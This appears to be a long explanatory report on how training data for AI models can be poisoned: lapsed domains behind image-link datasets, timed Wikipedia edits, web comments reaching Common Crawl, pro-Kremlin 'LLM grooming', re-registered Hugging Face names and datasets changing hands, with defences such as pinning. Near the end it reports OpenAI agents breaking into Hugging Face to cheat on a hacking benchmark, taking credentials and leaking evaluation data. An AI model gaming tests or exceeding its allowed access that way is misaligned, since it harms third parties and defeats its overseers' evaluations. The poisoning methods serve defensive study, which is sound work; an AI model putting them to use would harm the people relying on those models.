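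An exact comparison of hashes found two more domains. Both registrations had lapsed, but each site still had the same owner, and the images had changed only because somebody had re-encoded them.

LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only numerical summaries of what each picture showed, which they compared with images they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The team inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

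That is good evidence against a large, crude attack on either dataset, but a careful attacker could have escaped notice. A few thousand domains is only about 0.1% of those with changes, and 1,000 poisoned images spread over many small sites would not have put any of them in the top 700. In CC-3M, an attacker could have stayed below the ten-image cut-off. Small alterations to a picture can also leave its summary almost the same. Swapping pictures for a few weeks between the two downloads and then restoring them would have left no difference to detect.

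The purchase date is also a weak test of who controls a site, because it can stay the same when a company is sold along with its domains or when an intruder gets into the server. The search covered only two of the ten datasets and stopped in August 2022.

Governments have since taken the threat seriously but have not documented a case. The NSA and its partners warned in 2025 that split-view poisoning is fairly straightforward and within reach of attackers with few resources. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, stated that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The guidance describes no incidents, so readers cannot tell whether any involved lapsed domains.

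### Newer lists

The programme committee that accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protections are absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. That is slightly overstated, since PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes, though most download scripts did not check them.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to offer hashes of the images. Checking these hashes stops the attack, but it also discards every image that has changed for innocent reasons. The three 2023 datasets in the table came out after the first version of the paper and had no hashes, though CommonPool, from the same year, did include them. Whether a newer dataset is vulnerable therefore depends on whether its compilers published hashes and whether the user's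 download tool checks them.

Later studies have mostly measured how many links still work, which only partly reflects how many domains have lapsed. A link can fail because a webmaster deleted one picture from a domain that is in no danger of lapsing, or work because a new owner has revived a lapsed domain. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried were dead, and considered it unlikely that a link that was dead when the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained would work now. That is probably right for most links, but someone who re-registers a lapsed domain can make its links work again.

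New datasets are still published without the documents themselves. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 122 million documents from German academic websites, released as an index with a tool for retrieving the originals. Lapsed domains are probably a small risk, because the crawls started from about 150 domains of institutions that award doctorates, which are unlikely to let their registrations expire. Changes made without malicious intent are harder to rule out. Of the distinct texts extracted from 26 crawls between 2012 and 2025, only 32% of those from web pages and 58% of those from PDFs appeared in more than one crawl, partly because each crawl reached only about half of the available addresses. The index identifies each document by a hash of its extracted text, so a user who repeats the extraction can at least tell when the text has changed.

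People still build training sets from old lists. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) released a training set that includes about 325.5 million images from DataComp, the project behind CommonPool. A model wrote a new caption for each picture from the picture itself. This should weaken the attack that Carlini and colleagues tested, which needs the old caption to stay attached to the new picture. But it doesn't restore the original picture, and the new owner of a domain would now influence the caption as well.

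*Theia* (2026) describes a download of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, another dataset published as links. The software checked that each file had arrived complete, to avoid saving an error page as an image. When a link failed permanently, the software replaced it with another from the remaining 1.7 million. These steps handle dead links sensibly, but a complete and valid image from a domain's new owner would pass the checks.

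The NSA and its partners advise curators to download their own data again periodically and to remove or flag whatever has changed. *VisoGender* (2023), a test set for gender bias with hand-picked links, promises a similar check every six months, including random checks of the images themselves. A domain's new owner could still serve altered images for up to six months before the next check. For a list of several billion images, each check would also require downloading hundreds of terabytes, which few curators are likely to do twice a year.

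Where the law allows it, curators can avoid the problem by distributing the images as well as the links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents a dataset whose maintainers keep the images in their own archive because they understand them all to be in the public domain. A lapsed domain therefore can't change what users receive. The maintainers sometimes have to replace an image with one of about 25 million others, so users depend on them to do this carefully and to keep the archive secure.

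## Snapshots of the web and pages that strangers can edit

A stored snapshot, unlike a list of links, is exposed to strangers' changes only while its publisher is copying the pages. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker exploits this by editing a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot saves the edit before anyone reverts it.

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and language models have long trained on it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site and publishes regular snapshots, known as dumps, instead. Editors undo about half of the bad edits they catch within five minutes, so an attacker who vandalised an article at a random moment would probably achieve nothing. But the dump schedule is public, and Carlini and colleagues found that the software copied articles in a predictable order,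 so an attacker can try to time an edit to be live when the article is copied. The edit then stays in the dump even after editors fix the live page, and developers may train on it for years.

The researchers estimated how often this would work, without editing any articles themselves. They measured how long bad edits had lasted in 18 months of English Wikipedia's edit history, up to June 2022, and how accurately an outsider could have predicted when the dump would copy each article. About 32% of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. An attacker who tried once on every article would have got a bad edit into the dump for an estimated 6.5% of them.

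Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the range was 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so the timing is easier to predict. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, only on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach these rates. Their calculation leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on addresses that vandalise it. It also uses the timing that would have worked best in hindsight. On the other hand, it includes only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again after each revert.

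A much lower rate could still matter if an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the dataset. If 6.5% of bad edits end up in a dump, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 to get 250 included. The attacker couldn't spread them over several months, because editors would correct the earlier ones before the next dump. Making thousands of bad edits around a single date without getting banned seems hard, though an attacker who picked neglected articles would need fewer.

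### Random order and a one-day hold

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. In one, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place all day to be sure of success. Bad edits typically last five minutes, but a minority stay up far longer, which raises the average to 2.5 hours. The dump would therefore include a bad edit about a tenth of the time, protecting 89.5% of articles, provided the attacker didn't use extra accounts to restore the edit after each revert.

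The other defence is for Wikimedia to copy an article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before releasing the dump. Editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that reaches the dump would fall from 50% to 10%. Corrections are limited to trusted editors because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text.

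These percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually reverted. A plausible false statement that stays in an article for years would get past both defences and appear in every dump. Attackers could also move to quiet articles or to languages with few moderators.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the foundation doesn't appear to have announced either defence. It overhauled its dumps in January 2026. *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision to publish files from a new export system and drop the mid-month dump. A staff reply in Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that dumps once made on the 1st and the 20th now come out only on the 1st. An attacker has fewer dumps to target, but the date is as predictable as before. Neither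 discussion mentions random ordering or a hold, and the old system will keep producing its file of current articles.

The nearest thing to a hold is a score that leaves the decision to the user. Since May 2024, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*, the foundation's commercial service has rated how likely editors are to revert each version of an article. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next one. They will probably miss some good edits this way. One example in the documentation gives a 72% risk to an attempt to simplify a table cell by someone with more than 1,600 previous edits. Wikimedia Enterprise also gives a good argument for waiting when it warns that a single revision can't establish trust, however experienced the editor,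 because trust comes from other people revising the page afterwards.

Even an official dump can contain material that was never on the live site. In August 2025 a user of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, checked three of its official dumps and found an invented question and answer in each. The user's post, *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps*, adds that other people found similar pairs in two more. One answer contained a web address with the word "trap" in it, so the user suspected that the company had planted the pairs. Two invented posts per site would hardly affect a model.

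### From a comment box to a training set

Wikipedia is only a small part of the training data for large models. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of training text, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, Wikipedia's text may reach models more often through collections such as Common Crawl than through the dumps. Making the dumps safer would not stop poisoned text from reaching models through those collections.

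Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page ends up in training data. The commenter doesn't need to own the site or know when a crawler will visit. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances that a page has comments, that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and that the page passes the developer's filters.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in their stored copies with test messages averaging about 37 words, and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the messages. General rules, such as those on length and repetition, passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, an English-language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three filters passed 5.5% of the pages that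 reached them.

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

The second line gives the number of pages an attacker picking at random would have to try before 250 poisoned documents ended up in the training set. Most pages have no comments, and an attacker who went only to pages that do would need to post about 6,300 times.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The 3.4% counts all pages that show comments, but in a separate sample, only about 23% of such pages accepted new comments without an account. If the attacker could post only where no account is needed, the 190,000 would rise to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would also block some comments. The researchers couldn't measure how many, because they posted only to private test sites to avoid harming real ones.

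The figure of 250 also comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were more than 30 times as long as a 37-word comment. So 190,000 is an estimate of what it takes to get 250 comments into a training set, and nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would plant a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes. But to reach that share, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which means more than 70 million comments in a crawl of 2.14 billion pages.

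The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with the poisoned test messages, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the messages over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve the pass rate. The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through probably depends mostly on the rest of the page.

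For this reason the researchers suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls to see what strangers have added. A developer could also drop comments altogether, but on a discussion forum that would remove most of the useful text.

Graf and colleagues found that advertisements don't work as a way to put text into Common Crawl's copies of other people's pages, even though ad networks place them without the site owner approving each one. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, and most ads load only when the scripts run. Among more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the ads appeared, but 75.9% of the slots held a separate embedded page whose text the crawler couldn't read.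 Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's topic suggestions and stray code rather than anything an advertiser wrote.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see what this removes, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase between 257 and 310 poisoned documents of each type. Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70.0%, but the trigger attached to them survived in only 6.7%, and no other trigger survived more often. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting could break many backdoors but gives much less protection against planted opinions, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

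### Propaganda and pranks

People are already trying to influence chatbots by putting false material on the web. A chatbot can pick it up in training or when it searches the web to answer a question. False claims found through search can appear in answers within hours, but the operator can stop them by blocking the site. If a chatbot learns a false claim in training, the claim appears only when the new model comes out, and blocking the site then makes no difference.

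Reports often confuse poisoned training data with misleading pages that a chatbot finds through live search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, they almost certainly found the ranking through live search, because a developer wouldn't have trained and released a new model in a day.

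The largest known effort is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that automatically republish propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic. It found the sites so unpleasant to use that it doubted they were meant for human readers.

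There is good evidence that these pages reach Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The lab goes further than its evidence when it concludes that these pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. Developers filter Common Crawl before using it, and the lab couldn't test the effect because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

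DFRLab instead tested older propaganda, by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times that year. But it reproduced nothing from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The model could not have learned articles by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, from the crawl, because they load through scripts and Common Crawl had saved only empty pages. Being in the crawl is therefore not enough to get into a model. Even the RT result shows only that the model had memorised the article, not that it would repeat the article's claims to someone who asked about the subject.

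Intent is easier to establish. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans include reference sites built for developers to scrape into training sets, and a campaign of more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. We can't tell from the plans whether any model learned from these sites or pages.

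Most measurements of chatbots' answers concern live search or can't separate its effects from those of training. Spider's Web's *Mój chatbot Władimir. Jak Rosjanie zatruwają wielkie modele językowe* (2026) describes a March 2025 test by NewsGuard, which rates news sources. Ten leading chatbots were tested on 15 of the Pravda network's common claims and repeated them in 33% of cases. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a higher rate for subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers, and contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites were repeated in 70% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 71% of Mistral Large's.

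In a test by the German broadcaster NDR, by contrast, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The tests do not really conflict, since NDR counted citations of one network, while GDI counted claims from any Kremlin-aligned site and chose subjects on which a search would find little else. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It calculated this by multiplying survey results, populations and search trends, so the true number could be far from this estimate.

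Activists opposed to AI companies' use of web content also post false material for crawlers to collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, another effect on live search. The posts may well end up in training data too, but a false claim about a famous person would be diluted there by a great deal of accurate text.

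### Trusting what many sites repeat

Carlini and colleagues note that an open crawl such as Common Crawl has neither a trusted original nor a trusted person who checks the changes. By contrast, a list of links can come with hashes of the original pictures, and Wikipedia has experienced editors who can identify bad edits. Large changes to a page in a crawl are not a useful warning, because site owners often rewrite their pages for ordinary reasons.

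The researchers suggest that developers could rely on agreement between websites instead, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. The researchers leave the details open because what counts as the same content depends on how a developer extracts the text and removes duplicates. For example, a developer who removed duplicates first could no longer count how many sites carried the same pair.

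This rule would work fairly well against someone who buys a few lapsed domains, but badly against the Pravda network, whose hundreds of sites repeat the same stories. Comments pose a similar problem, since one person can post the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites. The rule would also throw out accurate information that only one site has published, such as a local newspaper's report. On the thinly covered subjects that GDI studied, most of the sites that agree with one another may be propaganda sites.

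Counting independent sources would be better than counting websites, but it requires knowing who runs each site and where its material comes from. Investigators have worked some of this out for the Pravda network. According to Spider's Web, the French agency Viginum traced it to an IT company in Crimea. NDR found that 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels. A developer could use that information to count the whole network as one source, but nobody has done this work for most of the billions of pages in a crawl.

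## Dataset names and hosting platforms after an account changes hands

Even when a publisher uploads a dataset as complete files, users usually request it by name, and the name can pass to somebody else.

On Hugging Face, a dataset's name combines the publisher's account name with a title, as in bigcode/the-stack, a large collection of source code. Users can download the files with a line or two of code containing that name. Only one account can hold a name at a time, and a download comes from the current holder, which may not be the account that held the name when the user chose the dataset.

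### Renamed, transferred and deleted accounts

Suppose a university group publishes bird recordings on Hugging Face as riverlab/birdsong, and a company writes that name into its training code. The group later renames its account, or transfers the dataset to another account and deletes the riverlab account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the company's code keeps working and nobody there has reason to look at it.

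The redirect lasts only until somebody registers the old name. If a stranger registers riverlab and uploads a dataset called birdsong, the company's next download fetches the stranger's files. The company sees no error before or after the switch.

If the group deletes its account without transferring the dataset, downloads fail until somebody registers the account name and recreates the dataset. The failure is a useful warning, but an engineer might mistake it for a temporary fault, especially if downloads resume a week later.

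Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described both situations in September 2025. It studied models, which Hugging Face names in the same way as datasets, and found that anyone could register an account name after its holder deleted the account. It also found thousands of projects in public code that requested models under names a stranger could register.

Legit Security, another security company, had already reported the weakness. Its researchers renamed one of their own accounts, watched Hugging Face redirect the requests, and then registered the old name from a new account. To find real cases, they collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and checked which ones now redirected. They found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive had not saved every page. They demonstrated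 the takeover only on a model but said the same technique works on datasets.

Both companies sell security services, so they have an interest in making the danger sound large. The takeovers they demonstrated were real, but neither reports a takeover by an actual attacker.

### Google's and Microsoft's catalogues

Cloud companies offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues, so a customer can receive files from a re-registered name without visiting Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI puts a green tick beside models that Google has verified it can deploy. Unit 42 found models that still had the tick although their publishers' accounts no longer existed.

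The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access to the machine running it. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they got into a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where their access could have served as an entry point into a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

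Google had verified the original publisher's files, but its catalogue attached the verification tick to the name rather than to those files. The road-sign company in the earlier example made the same mistake by filing its approval under the dataset's name.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. A daily scan could still miss a deleted account name that somebody re-registers before the next scan, and Unit 42 doesn't say whether Google checks for this. Unit 42 also notified Microsoft, but neither Unit 42 nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports a fix. Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns, also listed vulnerable models.

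Security software can detect a model that opens a connection to an attacker's server, but a substituted dataset doesn't have to run any code. It could load normally and match the original except for a few hundred altered examples.

### Whether old names are still available

Hugging Face told Legit Security that it already had an internal mechanism to protect popular names. Legit Security's researchers had still registered sberbank-ai, the former name of the ai-forever account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face added the name to its blocklist by hand after the researchers reported it.

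Unit 42 later found that anyone could still register other deleted names, and it wrote that the risk "still exists" after discussing it with the companies. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced a general ban on re-registration since then, or to have published the criteria for its blocklist. It is therefore safest to assume that a stranger can register an old name unless Hugging Face has specifically blocked it.

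According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a user transferring a dataset between organisations needs administrator rights in the source organisation and at least write permission in the destination. This prevents unauthorised transfers, but it doesn't protect the dataset's old name after an authorised one.

The rules for renaming a whole organisation are harder to find. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Tools Availability For The Step 3.7 Flash Model*, a contributor who wasn't on staff looked for a public statement on whether old dataset names keep working after such a change. They found nothing clear and suggested testing both names.

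GitHub's *Renaming an organization* warns that after a name change, the old name becomes available for someone else to claim. GitHub does retire some names to prevent their reuse, and Legit Security recommended that Hugging Face do the same.

### Links that outlive an ownership epoch

Several other systems let people attach something to a name that can later change hands. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured how often this causes problems for web domains. They call a link a zombie if it still works after the ownership epoch in which it was created has ended.

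The systems studied check domain ownership at different times. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) connects domains to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older "on-chain" method checks once that the user controls the domain, then records the link on the Ethereum blockchain with no expiry date. Maven Central, a public library of Java software, also checks once, so whoever owned example.com at the time can publish software under the name com.example indefinitely.

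Web certificates, which let a browser confirm that a server controls its domain, expire after a fixed period. ENS's newer "gasless" method keeps the link in the domain's own records and checks it at every use.

| System | When it checks ownership | Share of links that are zombies | How long zombies last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, on-chain | Once | 24% | Until a new owner replaces the link, which none has done |
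| Maven Central | Once | 15% | Permanently |
| Certificates for new domains | When issued, with an expiry date | About 3% | A median of 75 days |
| ENS, gasless | At every use | None, by design | Typically minutes, while computers keep an old record |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The on-chain figure covers 1,882 links made over about seven years, and the Maven figure covers 31,853 names built up over about twenty. The certificates belong to domains registered during a six-month study. New domains are especially likely to disappear quickly, so the share for the whole web is probably below 3%.

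The design still seems to explain much of the difference. Most zombies in the two check-once systems appeared when somebody failed to renew a domain and nothing then removed the link. Certificate authorities cancelled only 4.3% of the zombie certificates early, so most lasted until they expired. More than 10,000 gasless links have stopped working since late 2025 because the domain's record disappeared, and all of them would still work under the on-chain method.

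The true shares may be higher, because the researchers could detect new registrations but not sales that kept the old registration. They could also miss domains that someone re-registered immediately after they lapsed.

In Maven Central, 214 zombie names published new software after somebody re-registered the domain behind them. The publisher could be the former owner, who keeps the right to publish, or a new owner who has taken over the name. The researchers didn't establish which, or whether any of the software was malicious. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains, but some of these names were publishing as recently as 2026.

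The study didn't include dataset names, so applying its results to them is an inference. A company that reviews a dataset once and approves it by name has a check-once system, and its approval remains in place even if the account changes hands. The share of affected names is probably lower than in Maven Central, because a domain lapses when nobody pays for it, while a Hugging Face name normally becomes free only when its holder renames or deletes the account.

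Putting an expiry date on approvals would limit the damage. If they lapsed after a year, a company could use a stranger's files for at most a year before somebody had to look at the dataset again. That is a long time if the company trains models every month, so the approval period should depend on how often the company downloads the data.

Checking a name at every use does not by itself protect users. Hugging Face already looks up a name's current holder at every request, so if a stranger has taken over the name, the user receives the stranger's files. The gasless method has a similar limit. It confirms that a domain's current owner approves the link, but a stranger who registers a lapsed domain can approve a link to a different wallet.

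A useful check would compare the current account with the one the company originally reviewed. For example, a platform could give each account a permanent number that the next holder of the name doesn't inherit, and the download tool could stop if the number changed. This check would miss the sale of an account, since the number would stay the same.

### What pinning stops

Pinning a dataset request to a specific version makes it much less important who holds the dataset's name. Hugging Face stores each dataset in Git, which saves successive versions of its files and gives each version, or commit, its own fingerprint. A request pinned to a commit should return either the version the user reviewed or nothing.

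If a stranger takes over riverlab/birdsong and uploads new files, the company's pinned download fails because the reviewed version isn't among them. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face officially advises pinning to prevent such takeovers. A more careful stranger could upload a saved copy of the original with its full history and add a poisoned version on top. The pinned download would then succeed and still fetch the original recordings.

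Pinning also protects against a rightful owner who makes a bad change, and against an intruder who has stolen the owner's password and uploads a new version.

The user has to pin the fingerprint, not a tag, which is a readable label such as "v1.0". According to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*, people who manage a dataset can delete its tags. They could then attach the same label to a different version.

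Users who pin a dataset to one version don't receive corrections either. If the publisher finds and removes 300 bad recordings, a company that pinned the earlier version keeps training on them until someone reviews the new version and changes the pin. Software that automatically moves every pin to the latest version would deliver the corrections, but also any files uploaded by a stranger who had taken over the account.

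A fingerprint doesn't help if the files have disappeared, so Unit 42 recommends that organisations thoroughly check anything important and then keep their own copy. This advice was written for models, but it works equally well for datasets. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes several ways to duplicate a dataset, and the quick method on the website combines all the earlier versions into one. A company that uses this method should record the original fingerprint separately, because the copy will have a different one.

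Pinning a dataset version doesn't remove poison that the reviewers missed, and it doesn't stop the pictures behind a list of links from changing. A customer who gets data through someone else's catalogue also depends on whether the catalogue's operator pinned it.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

A pinned request still relies on the platform to return the right files, unless the user's software recomputes and checks their fingerprint. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and gained enough access to make this a practical concern.

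Intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset. The company automatically processes uploaded datasets, and this one exploited weaknesses in that process to run code on the company's machines. The intruders then obtained credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The dataset caused harm before anyone had trained a model on it, and it put at risk a platform that also held other people's data.

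Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that users host on the platform. It also checked the software it distributes and found it clean.

At that point Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributed the main intrusion to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging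 Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, and that the benchmark's maintainers had not been involved. Hugging Face's chief executive said that OpenAI had had no malicious intent (Help Net Security, *OpenAI*, 2026).

This motive makes poisoning unlikely, because altering training data wouldn't have helped the agents find answers. But they could probably have altered some. OpenAI reported in August that the agents found 14 exposed user credentials with write permission, and such credentials let an outsider change a dataset without the account changing hands. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less central model in the incident, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. This exposed data rather than poisoning it, but it means the agents added material to at least one public dataset.

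"No evidence of tampering" is also weaker than proof that nothing changed. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine, a good basis for its finding, but it published the statement within days of the intrusion. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that the company later corrected its account of how long the campaign had lasted and which datasets were involved. Dubach also points out that finding no unauthorised change in the company's released software doesn't establish that the agents lacked the access to make one, a distinction that applies equally to datasets.

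Users who had saved a dataset's fingerprint before July could check the files themselves, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

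## Datasets whose owner, maintainer or supplier changes

Control of a dataset can change without the previous holder's involvement, as when a stranger re-registers an abandoned account name. It can also pass by agreement, as when a company sells its business or a volunteer hands over a project. A lawful successor often receives the original account, passwords and signing keys, which a stranger could not get, so the successor's new files can carry a valid signature.

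| What happens | What the new holder usually gains | What existing users keep |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells itself or its data | Accounts, domains, signing keys, customer contracts and control of future releases | Copies they have already downloaded and checked |
| A bankrupt company's assets go to a buyer | Whatever the court lets the buyer take, sometimes free of old claims | The same copies, though the old supplier's promises may be worth little |
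| A volunteer maintainer hands over | The right to publish updates, often alongside the old maintainer | Earlier versions and the licence that came with them |
| A developer hires a new labelling firm | The developer's instructions and influence over future labels | Labels that the old firm delivered |
| A publisher withdraws a dataset | Nothing, because there is no new holder | Copies in circulation, with no further corrections |

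Permission to use a dataset can end while the user still has the files. An open licence normally continues to cover the versions released under it, but a new owner may choose different terms for later versions. A commercial contract may let either side end the agreement when the supplier's ownership changes.

### Trusted software in new hands

The website polyfill.io provided code that helped older browsers run modern web pages. Site owners linked to the code instead of storing it themselves, so each visitor's browser fetched whatever polyfill.io sent that day. The Financial Times' web team once owned the domain, volunteers later took over, and in February 2024 the last maintainer sold it to a little-known company called Funnull. Funnull also bought the project's GitHub account, according to TechTarget. According to cside's *The Polyfill attack explained*, the project's creator had never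 owned the domain and had no influence over the sale.

Cloudflare (2024), which delivers and protects websites, distrusted the buyer and copied the code at the time of the sale. By June, polyfill.io was redirecting some visitors to betting sites. Cloudflare found traces of this in its records from 8 June, while the security company Sansec dated the first malicious activity to February. Because Cloudflare had made its copy four months earlier, it was then able to redirect its free customers' links to that copy at short notice.

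A dataset published as links depends in the same way on whoever currently controls the linked sites, and a training program that fetches files at every run depends on whoever currently controls the supplier. Spot checks may not help, because a supplier could send different files to different visitors, as polyfill.io could by generating its code separately for each request. A developer who trains on stored files is much less exposed to such changes. A website owner could remove polyfill.io's bad code by changing one link, but a model trained on bad data is still affected after the downloads stop.

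Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, in their study of domains that change hands, cite a more recent precedent in which an attacker bought a company that made plugins for the website software WordPress. The founders had put the business up for sale in late 2024 after its revenue fell by 35–45%, and a buyer known only as "Kris" paid a six-figure sum in early 2025. The company's 30 or so plugins had a total of 400,000 installations, according to InfoQ's *Attacker Bought 30 WordPress Plugins on Flippa and Backdoored All of Them* (2026).

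The dates come from Anchor Hosting's *Someone Bought 30 WordPress Plugins and Planted a Backdoor*, by Austin Ginder, who found the malicious code on a customer's site. The buyer's first change, in August 2025, added a hidden way into every site that used the plugins. The accompanying note described it as a compatibility check. The code did nothing for eight months, then began inserting spam that only Google's crawler could see in April 2026. WordPress.org, which distributes the plugins, closed all 31 within two days. It had not reviewed the sale or told users about the new owner, and it had no procedure for doing either.

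Buying software in order to attack its users is an old tactic. *WordPress Supply Chain Attacks* (2018), by the security company Wordfence, reported that the attacker had bought the plugin for this purpose in all but one of the plugin attacks the company had uncovered.

Much of what exposes software plugins to a malicious buyer also applies to datasets. They too are hosted on public platforms, some users download each new version automatically, and their makers may be glad to sell when money runs short. A buyer could publish several harmless updates before adding any poison. The Next Web's *Someone bought 30 WordPress plugins and planted backdoors in all of them* points out that WordPress didn't require signatures on updates. Signatures might not have helped, though, since someone who buys a whole business can buy its signing key too.

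The incentive to buy a dataset and poison it is weaker, though. Spam can earn money within days, while the dataset's buyer has to wait for a developer to train a model on it and release the model, and may never find out whether anyone did.

Without paying anyone, somebody using the name Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases of xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021, when one overstretched volunteer maintained the project. Other accounts, which many people now suspect belonged to the same operation, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Two releases in early 2024 contained a hidden way into computers that used them. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it that March while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower.

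An attacker could use the same patient approach on a dataset that volunteers maintain, and no sale would alert its users. Jia Tan hid part of the attack in files presented as test data, and put some of the code that activated it in the published download but not in the project's public history. A dataset's published files could also differ from what its public scripts would produce, so it is worth rebuilding a release from its sources where possible. But poisoned examples don't slow anything down, so users of a dataset couldn't count on a clue like the slowdown that Freund noticed.

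### 23andMe's bankruptcy

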